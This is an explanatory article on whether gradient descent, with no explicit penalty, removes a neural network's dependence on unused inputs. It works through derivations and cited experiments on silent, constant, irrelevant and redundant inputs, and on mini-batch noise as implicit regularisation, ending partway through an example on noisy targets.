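# Does gradient descent remove unused inputs when nothing penalises them?

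## What does it mean for an input to be unused, and for training to remove it?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training adjusts them until the function does some task well. Networks often receive more inputs than the task requires. For example, a network that sorts images of handwritten digits takes in every pixel, including those in the corners, where nobody writes. Training might remove the network's sensitivity to these inputs or leave it in place, which matters if something does appear in a corner.

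An analogy with biology suggests that training would remove an input the network never needs. The Mexican tetra is a river fish with eyes, but populations that ended up in dark caves repeatedly lost theirs, according to Knowable Magazine's *How the cavefish lost its eyes*. A comment under the forum post *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* compares such losses to those in neural networks. A network that trains on task A and then on task B often loses the circuits (groups of weights) that did task A, much as a species that changes environments often loses structures it needed only in the old one.

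### How a network trains

A *weight* is a number that multiplies a signal. A *hidden unit* sits between the inputs and the output. It multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products, adds one more adjustable number called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function. One common choice, which Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026), in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch*, explain for beginners, leaves a positive total as it is and turns a negative one into zero. Its name is ReLU, for rectified linear unit. Hidden unit $j$ therefore puts out

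$$a_j = \sigma\left(W_{j1}x_1 + W_{j2}x_2 + \dots + b_j\right),$$

where $x_k$ is the $k$-th input, $W_{jk}$ is the weight with which unit $j$ reads it, $b_j$ is the bias and $\sigma$ is the fixed function. The next layer takes these outputs as its own inputs and does the same again.

The *loss* is a single number for how wrong the network's outputs are. Alasmary (2026), in *Detailed Derivation of The Backpropagation Algorithm*, uses half the squared gap between output and target, averaged over the training examples. The *gradient* is a list of slopes, one per weight, and each slope gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone went up a little. In a *training step* every weight moves against its slope:

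$$W_{jk} \leftarrow W_{jk} - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{jk}}.$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $\eta$, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of the step. For a single example with loss $E$, Alasmary derives the slope as a product of two factors:

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial W_{jk}} = \delta_j\,x_k.$$

The factor $\delta_j$ is the unit's error, which is how fast the loss rises as the unit's total rises, and $x_k$ is the input that the weight multiplies.

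For example, a unit with no bias and no fixed function has inputs of 2 and 1, weights of 0.5 and 0.3, and a target of 2. Its output is 1.3, so the error is −0.7. Each weight's slope is the error times its input, which gives −1.4 and −0.7. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights become 0.64 and 0.37, and the output rises to 1.65. If the second input is 0 instead, its weight has a slope of zero however large the error is, and stays at 0.3.

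Training procedures differ in how many examples they use for each step. Full-batch gradient descent computes the slopes over the entire dataset. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) trains a network with 20 hidden units this way in a worked example, so its 100,000 passes through the data make 100,000 steps. Mini-batch stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, estimates the slopes for each step from a small random sample. With 42,000 images and batches of 100, one pass makes 420 steps. The estimates are right on average, but each batch has some error. Among 100 images, for example, a meaningless pixel may happen to be dark mostly on the sevens.

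*Plain gradient descent* means the full-batch version with nothing added. An *explicit cost* is something the designer adds, such as a penalty on large weights. Most practical training uses mini-batches and often an explicit cost as well, so a claim about plain gradient descent may not apply to the networks people use.

### The argument against removal

The case against expecting a network to behave like the fish has four steps.

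1. A weight that receives no gradient does not move.
2. So an unused input disappears only if something else acts on its weights. The candidates are weight decay (shrinking every weight by a small fraction at each step), competition for capacity (a useful input needs the units that the unused one occupies), and interference (learning something else changes the response, because both depend on the same weights or units).
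3. In evolution the metabolic cost of an organ drives its loss.
4. So the comparison with evolution misleads wherever a network pays no such cost for what it keeps.

Step 1 is close to arithmetic, as the example with the weight of 0.3 suggests. The move to step 2, which is about useless inputs, is less secure because step 1 applies only to weights without a gradient, and the weights on a useless input can still have one.

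The list of candidates in step 2 may also be incomplete. Even without an added penalty, a training procedure can favour some solutions over others that are equally good, which researchers call *implicit regularisation*. The randomness of mini-batches might cause this, and so might starting from very small weights. We also can't tell from the forum comment whether disuse alone is enough, because its network goes on to learn task B, which could easily cause interference.

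Step 3 is an empirical claim about animals. The evolutionary physiologist Nicolas Rohner defends it in Knowable Magazine, where he calls eyes "very expensive in terms of resources and energy". An older view held that cave fish lost their eyes because a fish with faulty eyes was no worse off in the dark. If some organs are lost this way, then animals can lose an organ even when nothing penalises keeping it, and the difference between fish and networks must be something other than a penalty.

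### Five kinds of unused input

People call an input unused in at least five situations, and the slope $\delta_j x_k$ is not the same in all of them.

A *silent input* is zero on every training example. In *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect*, Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio (2024) give the example of the corner pixels in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. According to *The MNIST Database*, the makers shifted each digit to put its centre of mass in the middle of a 28-by-28 field, which tends to keep ink away from the corners. In *Warning message while training the Model*, Cook (2018) told a user that those pixels were zero in all 42,000 of the user's images.

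An input that is always off during training, which *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) calls "unexcited", can still switch on afterwards. The paper describes a network that takes a date and returns the day of the week, with on-off inputs for the digits that mark the century. If the network trains only on dates from 1900 to 2099, the inputs specific to other centuries never switch on during training. They switch on when someone later asks about a date in 1850, and whatever weights they have then affect the answer.

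A *constant input* has the same non-zero value on every example. Inverting the MNIST images, so that paper counts as 1 and ink as 0, changes the corner pixels from silent to constant without adding any information. The user's software would give the same warning for both kinds of input because, as Cook added, any constant value triggers it. But they affect gradient descent quite differently. If $x_k$ is always $c$, the slope on its weight over the whole dataset is $c$ times the average of $\delta_j$. That average is also the slope on the unit's bias, so gradient descent changes the weight whenever it changes the bias, and the input in effect acts as a second bias.

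An *irrelevant input* varies in training but carries no information about the target. John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994), in *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem*, built a dataset with ten bits per example. The answer depends on whether five of the bits contain an odd or an even number of ones, and the other five are random. Under their definition, an input is irrelevant if learning its value never changes the probability of any answer, whichever subset of the other inputs one already knows. The definition has to cover every subset because any one of the five meaningful bits, seen alone, also gives no information about the answer. Checking every subset takes a lot of computation, which *A Review of Feature Selection Methods Based on Mutual Information* (2015) lists as a drawback. With ten inputs there are 512 subsets to check for each one, and with the 784 pixels of an MNIST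 image there are far too many to check.

One complication with this definition is that an input can be irrelevant in general but slightly informative in the training set, which is the only data gradient descent uses. John and colleagues trained on only 100 of the 1,024 possible examples. In a sample that small, a random bit will usually have some chance correlation with the answer, on the order of 0.1.

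Relevance can also depend on the network. For linear networks, whose units have no activation function, Beneventano and colleagues count an input as irrelevant if its product with the target averages to zero over the dataset. Suppose the target is $x^2$ and the values of $x$ are symmetric around zero. The product is then $x^3$, which averages to zero even though $x$ determines the target. A linear network cannot use $x$ to predict this target, but a network of ReLU units can. For ReLU networks, they use a stricter condition, under which an irrelevant input must be uninformative at every setting of the relevant inputs.

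A *redundant input* is informative, but other inputs already supply the same information. John and colleagues give the example of a property such as colour with four possible values and one on-off input for each, so that any three of the inputs determine the fourth. They call such an input "weakly relevant", meaning that it can be dropped without loss as long as its substitutes stay. *The All Relevant Feature Selection using Random Forest* (2011) uses the example of Madelon, an artificial dataset in which every input is either redundant or irrelevant. Madelon describes points in a five-dimensional space by their five coordinates and fifteen linear combinations of those coordinates, and adds several hundred irrelevant inputs. A network could do without any one of the twenty informative inputs, but if it ignored them all it could only guess. The word "unused" fits redundant inputs poorly, because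 a network can rely on one copy, rely on another, or spread its weight over both, and the loss may be the same each time.

Finally, a useful input can go unused because later layers don't use the hidden unit that reads it. Suppose a unit in a digit classifier reads a pixel in the middle of the image with a weight of 0.8, and all the unit's outgoing weights are zero. Changing the unit's total doesn't affect the loss, so $\delta_j$ is zero and the weight of 0.8 gets no gradient, even though the pixel varies and is informative. This can change, because the outgoing weights may have nonzero gradients that move them off zero.

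A similar case arises with ReLU units. Bhattacharjee and colleagues consider networks that compute income tax and are trained only on incomes up to 500,000 dollars. A unit that activates only above that level outputs zero on every training example, so it receives no gradient. The network still uses income as an input, but the upper part of its range is unused.

### What counts as removal

*Structural removal* means that all the weights that read the input go to zero. *Functional removal* means that the output stops depending on the input, whatever the individual weights are. Structural removal brings functional removal with it, but the reverse does not hold. In a network with one hidden layer, where $v_j$ is the weight from unit $j$ to the output $\hat y$, the sensitivity of the output to input $k$ is

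$$\frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial x_k} = \sum_j v_j\,\sigma'(z_j)\,W_{jk},$$

where $z_j$ is the unit's total and $\sigma'$ is the slope of the fixed function at that point. If every $W_{jk}$ is zero, so is the sum. The sum can also vanish while the $W_{jk}$ are large. The outgoing weights may be zero, as with the ignored unit above. Or the contributions may cancel: two units with identical biases and incoming weights, including 0.7 on the input in question, contribute nothing between them if their outgoing weights are +1 and −1.

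Beneventano and colleagues organise their study around this difference. They find it unsurprising that a trained network's output depends on the same inputs as the target, and ask whether the first layer's weights already exclude the irrelevant inputs or whether later layers discard them.

The two kinds of removal also need different tests. Checking for structural removal only requires looking at the weights, while checking for functional removal requires an experiment. For a silent input, the experiment has to use a value that doesn't occur in the training data, such as setting the corner pixel to 1, because the output's response to a pixel can't be measured while the pixel stays constant. In the small worked example, the input that was always zero kept its weight of 0.3, so setting it to 1 would shift the output by 0.3, even though it had no effect on the output during training.

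A network can lose a response and still relearn it easily. The ignored unit keeps its incoming weight of 0.8, so a few training steps that raise one outgoing weight may restore the response. A network that had also lost its incoming weights would have to relearn those too. To test how much survived, one can retrain the network on the lost response and compare the time it takes with the time a newly initialised network needs. If the retrained network learns much faster, much of the machinery behind the response had survived.

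Whether gradient descent removes unused inputs therefore depends on the kind of input and the kind of removal. An engineer who worries that a speck of dirt in the corner of a scan could change a reading needs functional removal of a silent input. Someone who inspects first-layer weights to see which pixels a network uses also needs structural removal, because otherwise the weights may highlight pixels that don't affect the output.

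## What does plain gradient descent do to the weights on an unused input?

The argument that gradient descent does not remove unused inputs starts from the claim that a weight with no gradient does not change. Whether this claim applies to a given unused input depends on where the gradient comes from.

A first-layer weight $W_{jk}$ can affect the loss only by changing the total of hidden unit $j$, which is why its slope on one example is the unit's error times the input, $\delta_j x_k$. Full-batch gradient descent averages this over the $n$ training examples:

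$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{jk}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_j^{(i)}\,x_k^{(i)}.$$

Every term in the average is zero if $x_k$ is zero on every example, or if $\delta_j$ is, as happens when later layers don't use the unit's output. The average can also be zero because positive and negative terms cancel. In the last two cases, a change elsewhere in the network can make the gradient nonzero again. The gradient stays at zero throughout training, whatever the other weights do, only if the input is silent, meaning that $x_k$ is zero on every example.

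The derivation doesn't depend on what comes after the first layer. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, use the same fact to study when SGD fails to find the few directions in the input that matter. Their setting covers any network that reads its inputs through a linear first layer, including transformers, the design behind most language models. For a single hidden unit that trains on one example at a time, they write the weights after $T$ steps as

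$$w_T = w_0 - \eta\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t\,x_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the whole list of inputs at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the unit's error. So the trained weights are the starting weights plus a weighted sum of training examples. If every example has a zero in position $k$, the sum does too, and the weight in that position is still the one it started with.

This assumes that the input has its own weights. A convolutional network applies one small set of weights across the whole image, so the weights it applies to a corner pixel are also applied to the middle, and they train normally.

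### Silent inputs keep their starting weights

Suppose a unit with no bias and no activation function has two inputs, and the target is $2x_1$. The first input is $+1$ or $-1$ equally often, and the second is always 0. The weights start at 0 and 0.7. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is $w_1 - 2$ for the first weight and 0 for the second. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first three steps take the first weight to 0.2, 0.38 and 0.54. After 50 steps, the first weight is 1.99 and the second is still 0.7.

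The loss is now almost zero, and it would be the same for any value of the second weight. But on a new example where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1, the output will be about 2.7 when it should be 2. Longer training on the same data can't correct this.

Linear regression with any number of inputs behaves in the same way. Put the training examples in the rows of a matrix $X$ and the targets in a vector $y$. The gradient is

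$$\nabla L = \frac{1}{n}X^\top(Xw - y),$$

which is again a weighted sum of the examples. We can split the starting weights into a part that is a combination of training examples and a part $w_\perp$ that is orthogonal to all of them, meaning that its product with every example is zero. Gradient descent changes the first part and never touches the second. With a small enough learning rate, the weights end at

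$$w_\infty = w_\perp + X^{+}y,$$

where $X^{+}y$ is the smallest set of weights that fits the data as well as possible. In the example, $w_\perp$ is $(0, 0.7)$ and $X^{+}y$ is $(2, 0)$.

A large part of the weights can stay unchanged even if no single input is always zero. For example, 100 images of 784 pixels span at most 100 directions in the space of possible images, which leaves at least 684 directions in which the weights never change. Beneventano and colleagues point out that linear regression finds the relevant inputs from any starting weights if it has an explicit penalty, but not otherwise.

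Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, worked out what the frozen weights do to a small ReLU classifier. They trained the first layer and held the output weights at fixed random signs. Their data vary in only some of the $d$ directions of the input space and are zero in the other $\ell$. The weights in those $\ell$ directions keep their random starting values, as in linear regression. At any point in the data, the sensitivity of the output to the unused directions is very likely to be at least

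$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{m}\cdot\frac{\ell}{2d}},$$

where $k$ of the $m$ hidden units are active at that point. If half the units are active and half the directions are unused, this comes to about 0.35. With 784 inputs whose values are around 1 in size, an example has a length of about 28, so a movement that is short by comparison could change the output considerably.

Melamed and colleagues also prove that a change confined to the unused directions can flip the network's classification. A steep slope at one point isn't enough to prove this, because ReLU units switch on and off along the way. The same direction works for every example, although the distance needed varies. The proof requires many more unused directions than hidden units, but their experiments suggest that the effect is broader. In one, they trained all the layers from standard starting weights on seven points along a line in a plane,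 and a small step off the line was enough to change the class. In another, they reduced MNIST to 32 directions, leaving 752 of the 784 unused, and trained a three-layer network. Dividing the first layer's starting weights by a constant made the network harder to fool in the unused directions and had almost no effect in the others. This is good evidence that the leftover starting weights cause the problem.

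*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) objects that the result comes from the particular setting, including a regime in which weights stay close to their starting values, and claims that the vulnerability disappears if training converges. Convergence can't change a weight whose gradient is always zero, but it can make the weight matter less. In Melamed and colleagues' result, the distance needed to flip an answer is proportional to the network's output on the original example. Under the logistic loss, which they use, the output on correctly classified examples keeps growing as training continues, so a fixed disturbance becomes less likely to outweigh it. This probably explains much of the disagreement. Convergence doesn't help in the example with the target $2x_1$, where the correct output has a fixed size and the error of 0.7 remains.

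Changing the optimiser doesn't move the weight either. *Momentum* adds a fraction of the previous step to the current one. *Adam*, a common optimiser, keeps running averages of each weight's slope and squared slope, and divides the first by the square root of the second plus a tiny constant. Both methods start these stored values at zero, so if the slope is always exactly zero, every step is zero too. If an input goes silent partway through training, however, its weight keeps moving for a while. With a momentum fraction of 0.9, the weight moves a further nine times the length of its last step, and it won't necessarily stop at zero.

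### Constant inputs share the work of the bias

Now let the second input in the example always be 1, and give the unit a bias that starts at 0. The output is $w_1x_1 + w_2 + b$. Because $x_1$ averages to zero, the slopes on $w_2$ and $b$ are both $w_2 + b$. The two numbers fall by equal amounts until they cancel, at $w_2 = 0.35$ and $b = -0.35$. Half the unnecessary weight remains, and the network now relies on the second input being 1. If that input were ever 0, the output would be too low by 0.35.

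Training can also increase the weight on a constant input. If the target is $2x_1 + 3$, $w_2$ and $b$ together have to supply the 3. Their difference stays at 0.7 and their sum goes to 3, so $w_2$ ends at 1.85 and $b$ at 1.15. The input carries no information because it never varies during training, but setting it to 0 would now cause an error of 1.85. A network trained on inverted MNIST images could make this kind of error when it receives an image with dark corners.

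### The task loss penalises irrelevant inputs

An irrelevant input that varies gets different treatment again. Suppose $x_2$ has an average of zero and a variance of $s^2$, and has nothing to do with $x_1$ or the target. Over a large population of examples, the loss is

$$L = \tfrac12(w_1 - 2)^2 + \tfrac12 s^2 w_2^2.$$

The second term has the same form as a penalty that a designer might add to keep weights small, with $s^2$ as its strength. Here it comes from the task itself. The irrelevant input adds random variation of $w_2x_2$ to the output, and the squared error counts that variation as a mistake. The slope on the weight is $s^2w_2$, so each step multiplies the weight by

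$$1 - \eta s^2.$$

The weight shrinks exponentially towards zero with no weight decay and no other explicit cost. How long this takes depends on how much the input varies. With a learning rate of 0.01:

| Second input | Variance $s^2$ | Steps to halve its weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $+1$ or $-1$ on every example | 1 | about 69 |
| $+1$ or $-1$ on one example in 100, otherwise 0 | 0.01 | about 6,900 |
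| $+1$ or $-1$ on one example in 10,000, otherwise 0 | 0.0001 | about 690,000 |
| Always 0 | 0 | never |

So the weight on a rare input can change almost as little as the weight on a silent one. After 100,000 full-batch steps, the weight on the input that appears once in 10,000 examples would have fallen from 0.7 to about 0.63.

These times depend on the units of measurement, because recording a length in millimetres instead of metres multiplies its variance by a million. Engineers often rescale every input to a variance of 1 before training, which would bring the rare input's half-life back to about 69 steps. Adam has a similar effect because it divides each slope by that slope's recent size. In full-batch training, the weights on the frequent and rare inputs would start with steps of the same length, although their slopes differ by a factor of 10,000. Neither method works for a silent input,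 because it never varies.

Real data contain many directions with little variance. Melamed and colleagues found that 86 directions account for 90% of the variance in MNIST and 153 for 95%. The other 631 share the last 5%. On average, each has less than a hundredth as much variance as one of the first 86, so a linear model would adjust its weights along them more than a hundred times more slowly. *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024) argues that this slow convergence makes classifiers easy to fool along low-variance directions. It proves results for logistic regression and two-layer linear networks. In its experiments, much longer training improved robustness, and so did second-order methods, which correct each step for the curvature of the loss. In the example above, such a method would divide the slope $s^2w_2$ by the curvature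 $s^2$ and could remove the weight in a single step, however small $s^2$ was.

The first step of the argument against removal therefore applies to silent inputs but not to irrelevant ones, whose gradient usually points towards removal.

With a finite dataset, though, the weight on an irrelevant input doesn't usually go all the way to zero. Suppose the target is $2x_1$ plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Gradient descent will use any chance correlation between the irrelevant input and this noise to reduce the loss. The weight settles at a value whose typical size is

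$$\frac{\sigma}{s\sqrt{n}}.$$

If $\sigma$ and $s$ are both 1, this is about 0.1 for 100 examples and 0.01 for 10,000. A weight that starts at 0.7 shrinks to about that size, while a weight that starts at zero grows to it, so training can create a dependence on a useless input. The exception is a target that the other inputs fit perfectly, because that leaves no noise for the irrelevant input to match.

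Each leftover weight of this kind adds little error, but many of them together can add a noticeable amount. With $p$ irrelevant inputs and many more examples ($n$) than inputs, the extra squared error on new data is roughly $\sigma^2p/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the unavoidable noise. A hundred irrelevant columns in a table with 1,000 rows would therefore raise the squared error by about a tenth of the noise variance.

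### A second layer can close the path first

In a network with more layers, the output can stop depending on an irrelevant input before the first-layer weight reaches zero. The simplest case is a chain of two weights with output $a\,w\,x$, where $x$ is irrelevant. The loss contains the term $\tfrac12 s^2a^2w^2$, so its slopes are $s^2a^2w$ for $w$ and $s^2aw^2$ for $a$. Each slope is proportional to the square of the other weight, so as either weight shrinks, gradient descent shrinks the other more slowly.

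We can find the end point from *gradient flow*, the limit of gradient descent as its steps become infinitely small:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -s^2a^2w, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = -s^2aw^2.$$

Multiplying the first equation by $2w$ and the second by $2a$ gives the same right-hand side, $-2s^2a^2w^2$. So $w^2$ and $a^2$ fall at the same rate, and their difference never changes. If $a$ starts at 0.3 and $w$ at 0.5, the difference is $0.25 - 0.09 = 0.16$. The product $aw$ goes to zero, so $a$ ends at 0 and $w$ at 0.4. Ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 and $s^2 = 1$ conserves the difference almost exactly and leaves $w$ at 0.3999.

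This is functional removal without structural removal, because the first-layer weight keeps 80% of its starting value. If $a$ started at 0.5 and $w$ at 0.3 instead, the first-layer weight would go to zero and $a$ would stay nonzero. Beneventano and colleagues prove that shrinking also stops in deeper linear networks once the later layers no longer pass on the input's signal.

Gradient descent does finish removing the irrelevant weight if the second weight also multiplies a useful input. Let the output be $a(wx + ux_1)$, where $x_1$ is the useful input and the target is again $2x_1$. Training has to make $au$ equal to 2, so $a$ can't go to zero. The slope on the irrelevant weight is still $s^2a^2w$, but now it reaches zero only when $w$ does. From starting values of $a = 0.3$, $w = 0.5$ and $u = 0.3$, gradient flow ends at about $a = 1.37$, $u = 1.46$ and $w = 0$. Near the end, at a learning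 rate of 0.01, the irrelevant weight halves about every 37 steps. None of this changes the result for a silent input, because $s^2$ is zero and so every slope on its weight is still zero.

ReLU networks are less predictable because a ReLU unit learns only from the examples that activate it, and an input that is irrelevant overall may correlate with the remaining error on those examples. Beneventano and colleagues note that some weights on irrelevant inputs can then grow. This is a reason to look at experiments on real networks as well as the small derivations.

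### How much suppression do experiments find?

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested whether networks suppress information that their task doesn't need. They made 100,000 images for their main experiments, each showing one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They trained two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to recognise one of these properties while the other two varied independently of it. Each training set had 3,430 images and seven values of each property. They then froze the network and trained a simple linear classifier, called a *decoder*, to read each property from the activity of the upper layers.

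A decoder could identify colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet. In a second dataset, of large letters made up of small letters, decoders could identify either letter from the same untrained layer more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% by guessing. Training made the property needed for the task easier to decode and the irrelevant properties harder, but decoders still identified the irrelevant properties better than chance.

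This partial suppression isn't clean evidence about plain gradient descent. Hermann and Lampinen trained the image networks with Adam, batches of 64 images and a weight decay of 0.0001, any of which might have contributed. Shape and colour also aren't single inputs, and a network can't drop the pixels that carry colour because the same pixels carry shape.

In a smaller experiment in the same paper, which is closer to the question, Hermann and Lampinen trained a five-layer network on 256 examples by full-batch gradient descent. The inputs were 32 bits in two groups of 16. One group contained an easy clue to the answer that a single linear layer could extract, and the other contained a harder clue that required comparing bits. They varied how well the easy clue predicted the answer. Even when it had no predictive value, a decoder that read only the last hidden layer could recover the value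 of a single bit from the easy clue's group with about 80% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. The earlier layers had therefore passed on information about that bit.

These irrelevant bits could be decoded, so their first-layer weights can't have been zero, and structural removal had not happened. The output might still have ignored the bits, as in the chain of two weights, because a decoder measures what a layer contains, not how the network uses it. The shrinking may also have been unfinished. At the learning rate of 0.001, the rule for a single linear layer gives a half-life of about 2,800 steps for a bit that is on half the time, but the rate in a deeper network could be quite different.

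Leftover sensitivity to irrelevant inputs should make predictions worse, so accuracy on new examples is a more practical test. In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) measured this on tables, where each column is an input and each row an example. They assembled 45 datasets, limited the main training sets to 10,000 rows, and tried about 400 settings of each model on each dataset. They studied useless columns using the classification tasks with numerical columns.

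They first checked that such columns are common. They ranked the columns by importance, removed the least important ones and retrained a model built from decision trees. It lost little accuracy even with half the columns removed. A model trained only on the removed columns did poorly, so most of them were uninformative rather than duplicates of the columns that were kept.

Removing these columns narrowed the gap between the tree-based models and a ResNet, which in this study is a fully connected network with shortcuts between layers. Adding columns of random numbers widened it. The ResNet evidently failed to ignore irrelevant inputs, even though it trained on mini-batches and the search included settings with weight decay, from 0.00000001 to 0.001. The experiment doesn't show whether the network fitted chance correlations or kept some of its random starting weights. It may have kept some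 of those weights especially because training stopped early, once accuracy on held-out data no longer improved. In most of the few datasets with at least 50,000 rows, more training data appeared to reduce the gap. Chance correlations would produce that pattern, but Grinsztajn and colleagues did not study it rigorously.

They attribute the ResNet's weakness to *rotation invariance*. If a table has one informative column and one column of noise, replacing them with their sum and their difference, each divided by $\sqrt2$, rotates the data. Both new columns contain some signal and some noise, so neither can be dropped. *A case where a spindly two-layer linear network whips any neural network* (2020) explains why gradient descent on a fully connected first layer makes the same predictions for both tables, provided the starting weights are zero or come from a distribution that favours no direction,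 such as independent normal draws with equal variance. Training then gains nothing from the noise having its own column in the original table. A decision tree does benefit, because it splits the data on one column at a time.

Grinsztajn and colleagues confirmed this by randomly rotating their datasets. The ResNet's accuracy barely changed, while the other models got worse, enough that the neural networks overtook the trees. The paper also cites a 2004 theorem by Andrew Ng, which shows that the number of examples a rotation-invariant method needs in the worst case grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant inputs. The estimate $\sigma^2p/n$ scales similarly, since $n$ must grow in proportion to $p$ to keep the error constant.

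*Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) reports an experiment with plain gradient descent, which the tabular networks did not use. A three-layer ReLU network with 784 image inputs, 256 units in each of its two hidden layers and about 268,000 weights was trained for 5,000 steps on full batches of 60,000 images. In one version, the network also received noise inputs and inputs that gave the correct label. It could have solved the task from the label inputs alone, but after training it still used the pixels and the noise.

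A second network did rely almost entirely on the label inputs. Its first layer was "spindly", meaning it replaced each input weight with a product of two weights. The gradient for each factor is proportional to the other factor, so weights that are already sizeable and consistently useful grow fastest. The comparison shows that a network can learn to ignore noise inputs without an explicit penalty, but a standard fully connected layer doesn't do so reliably.

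*Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026) extends the negative result from the squared loss to the logistic loss, which classifiers commonly use. It proves a limit on how well any rotation-invariant method can learn when only a few inputs matter and the training labels are random draws from the true probabilities. The proof doesn't cover data that vary more in some directions than in others, although the gap also appears there in experiments.

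TabPFN, a newer kind of tabular network, ignores irrelevant columns without gradient descent on the new table. It is a transformer that its developers trained in advance on millions of artificial datasets. It takes the new table's labelled rows as part of its input and predicts the missing labels without changing any weights. In *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, Hu and Ghelichi (2026) gave it 1,500 rows with two informative columns and added random columns to raise the total from 4 to 512. It ranked positive cases above negative ones well throughout, and the two informative columns always received the most attention, a measure of how strongly the network draws on each part of its input.

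TabPFN's artificial training datasets included unimportant columns, so it was trained in part to pick out the useful ones. A network trained on a single table instead starts with random weights on every column and has to shrink the weights on the useless ones. Hu and Ghelichi's result shows that the weakness found in 2022 isn't common to all neural networks on tables, but it leaves open how well gradient descent removes irrelevant columns when a network trains on the table directly.

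## Can training noise or a small starting point do the work of a cost?

With full-batch gradient descent, an irrelevant input can stop affecting the output even though its first-layer weights remain large. Beneventano and colleagues argue that the noise in mini-batch SGD drives these weights to zero without any penalty on them.

Their main experiments use artificial data, so they know which inputs matter. Each example has 15 random inputs. The target is the sum of the first five, or the sine of that sum, so the other ten are irrelevant. They generated 5,000 examples and entered each one twice, adding a small random amount to the target in one copy and subtracting it in the other. They then trained small networks from the same starting weights in three ways: with full-batch descent, with SGD at several batch sizes, and with full-batch descent plus a penalty on large weights.

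All the networks reached similar losses, but under full-batch descent the first-layer weights on the irrelevant inputs stopped shrinking before they reached zero. SGD and the penalised version kept shrinking them, and SGD shrank them faster when the learning rate was larger relative to the batch size. The later layers showed no such pattern.

The evidence from real images is weaker. On MNIST, smaller batches made the first layer's weights a better guide to which parts of the image the network used. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Beneventano and colleagues froze a trained image network and trained a new three-layer classifier on its 512 outputs. Nobody knows in advance which outputs are irrelevant, so they first trained the classifier with strong weight decay and found that it needed only nine directions. They report that SGD also isolates the relevant directions,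 but the before-and-after comparison they display used SGD and weight decay together, so it can't show what noise does alone.

### Uneven steps shrink a weight faster

For linear networks, Beneventano and colleagues prove how much one step shrinks the first-layer weight on an irrelevant input. Full-batch descent multiplies the weight by

$$1 - \eta\,g\,s^2,$$

and SGD multiplies it, on average, by

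$$1 - \eta\,g\,s^2 - \frac{\eta^2}{2B}\,g^2c^2.$$

Here $s^2$ is the variance of the input, $B$ is the batch size, and $g$ measures how strongly the later layers pass on the signal. In the two-weight chain with output $a\,w\,x$, $g$ is $a^2$. The quantity $c^2$ reflects how much the squared input varies between examples.

The extra term exists because some batches shrink the weight more than others. Suppose the full-batch factor is $1-\alpha$ and there are two batches, one of which shrinks the weight by $\delta$ less and the other by $\delta$ more. After both,

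$$(1-\alpha+\delta)(1-\alpha-\delta) = (1-\alpha)^2 - \delta^2,$$

which is smaller than the full-batch result. (The paper prints a plus sign before $\delta$ in both factors, which is a slip.)

One of the paper's examples has two training points, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a target of 0 for both, so the average of $x^2$ is 5. If $\eta a^2$ is 0.05 and $a$ barely changes, two full-batch steps multiply the weight by $0.75^2$, or about 0.56. Two single-example steps, one on each point, multiply it by $0.95 \times 0.55$, or about 0.52.

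The speed-up is usually much smaller than this. With a learning rate of 0.01, $g$ and $s^2$ equal to 1 and $c^2$ equal to 2, the extra term adds 1% to the shrinkage for batches of one example and 0.01% for batches of 100. The cancellation also requires SGD to go through the whole dataset before repeating an example. If SGD instead draws each batch independently, the average weight over many runs shrinks at the full-batch rate, but the weight in a typical run still shrinks slightly faster.

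The larger problem is that the extra term contains $g^2$, so it also vanishes once the later layers stop passing on the signal.

Beneventano and colleagues show how often this happens in a *diagonal network*, where each input has its own chain of weights, one per layer, with no connections between chains. Under full-batch descent, the weight that starts out smallest in a chain reaches zero first, and the others then stop moving. The smallest weight is equally likely to be in any layer. For each irrelevant input, the chance that it is in the first layer is therefore one divided by the depth. The chance that the first layer drops every irrelevant input is at most

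$$\text{depth}^{-(\text{number of irrelevant inputs})}.$$

With two layers and ten irrelevant inputs, the chance that the first layer drops all ten is 1 in 1,024. This understates how well full-batch descent does, because the first layer still drops five of them on average.

Fully connected networks differ because their outgoing weights also carry signals from useful inputs, which can keep $g$ above zero. But irrelevant weights can remain in these networks for another reason. A linear network with 15 hidden units and one output adds the units' signals into a single number, so at any moment 14 of the 15 independent combinations of those units don't affect the output. Gradient descent doesn't shrink the irrelevant weights along those 14 combinations.

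### Noisy targets keep the weights moving

Noise in the targets can restart the shrinking after full-batch descent has stopped. Suppose training has left the chain $a\,w\,x$ at $a = 0$ and $w = 0.4$. The two training examples both have an input of 1, with targets $+1$ and $-1$. The best prediction is 0, which the chain already makes, so the full-batch gradient is zero.

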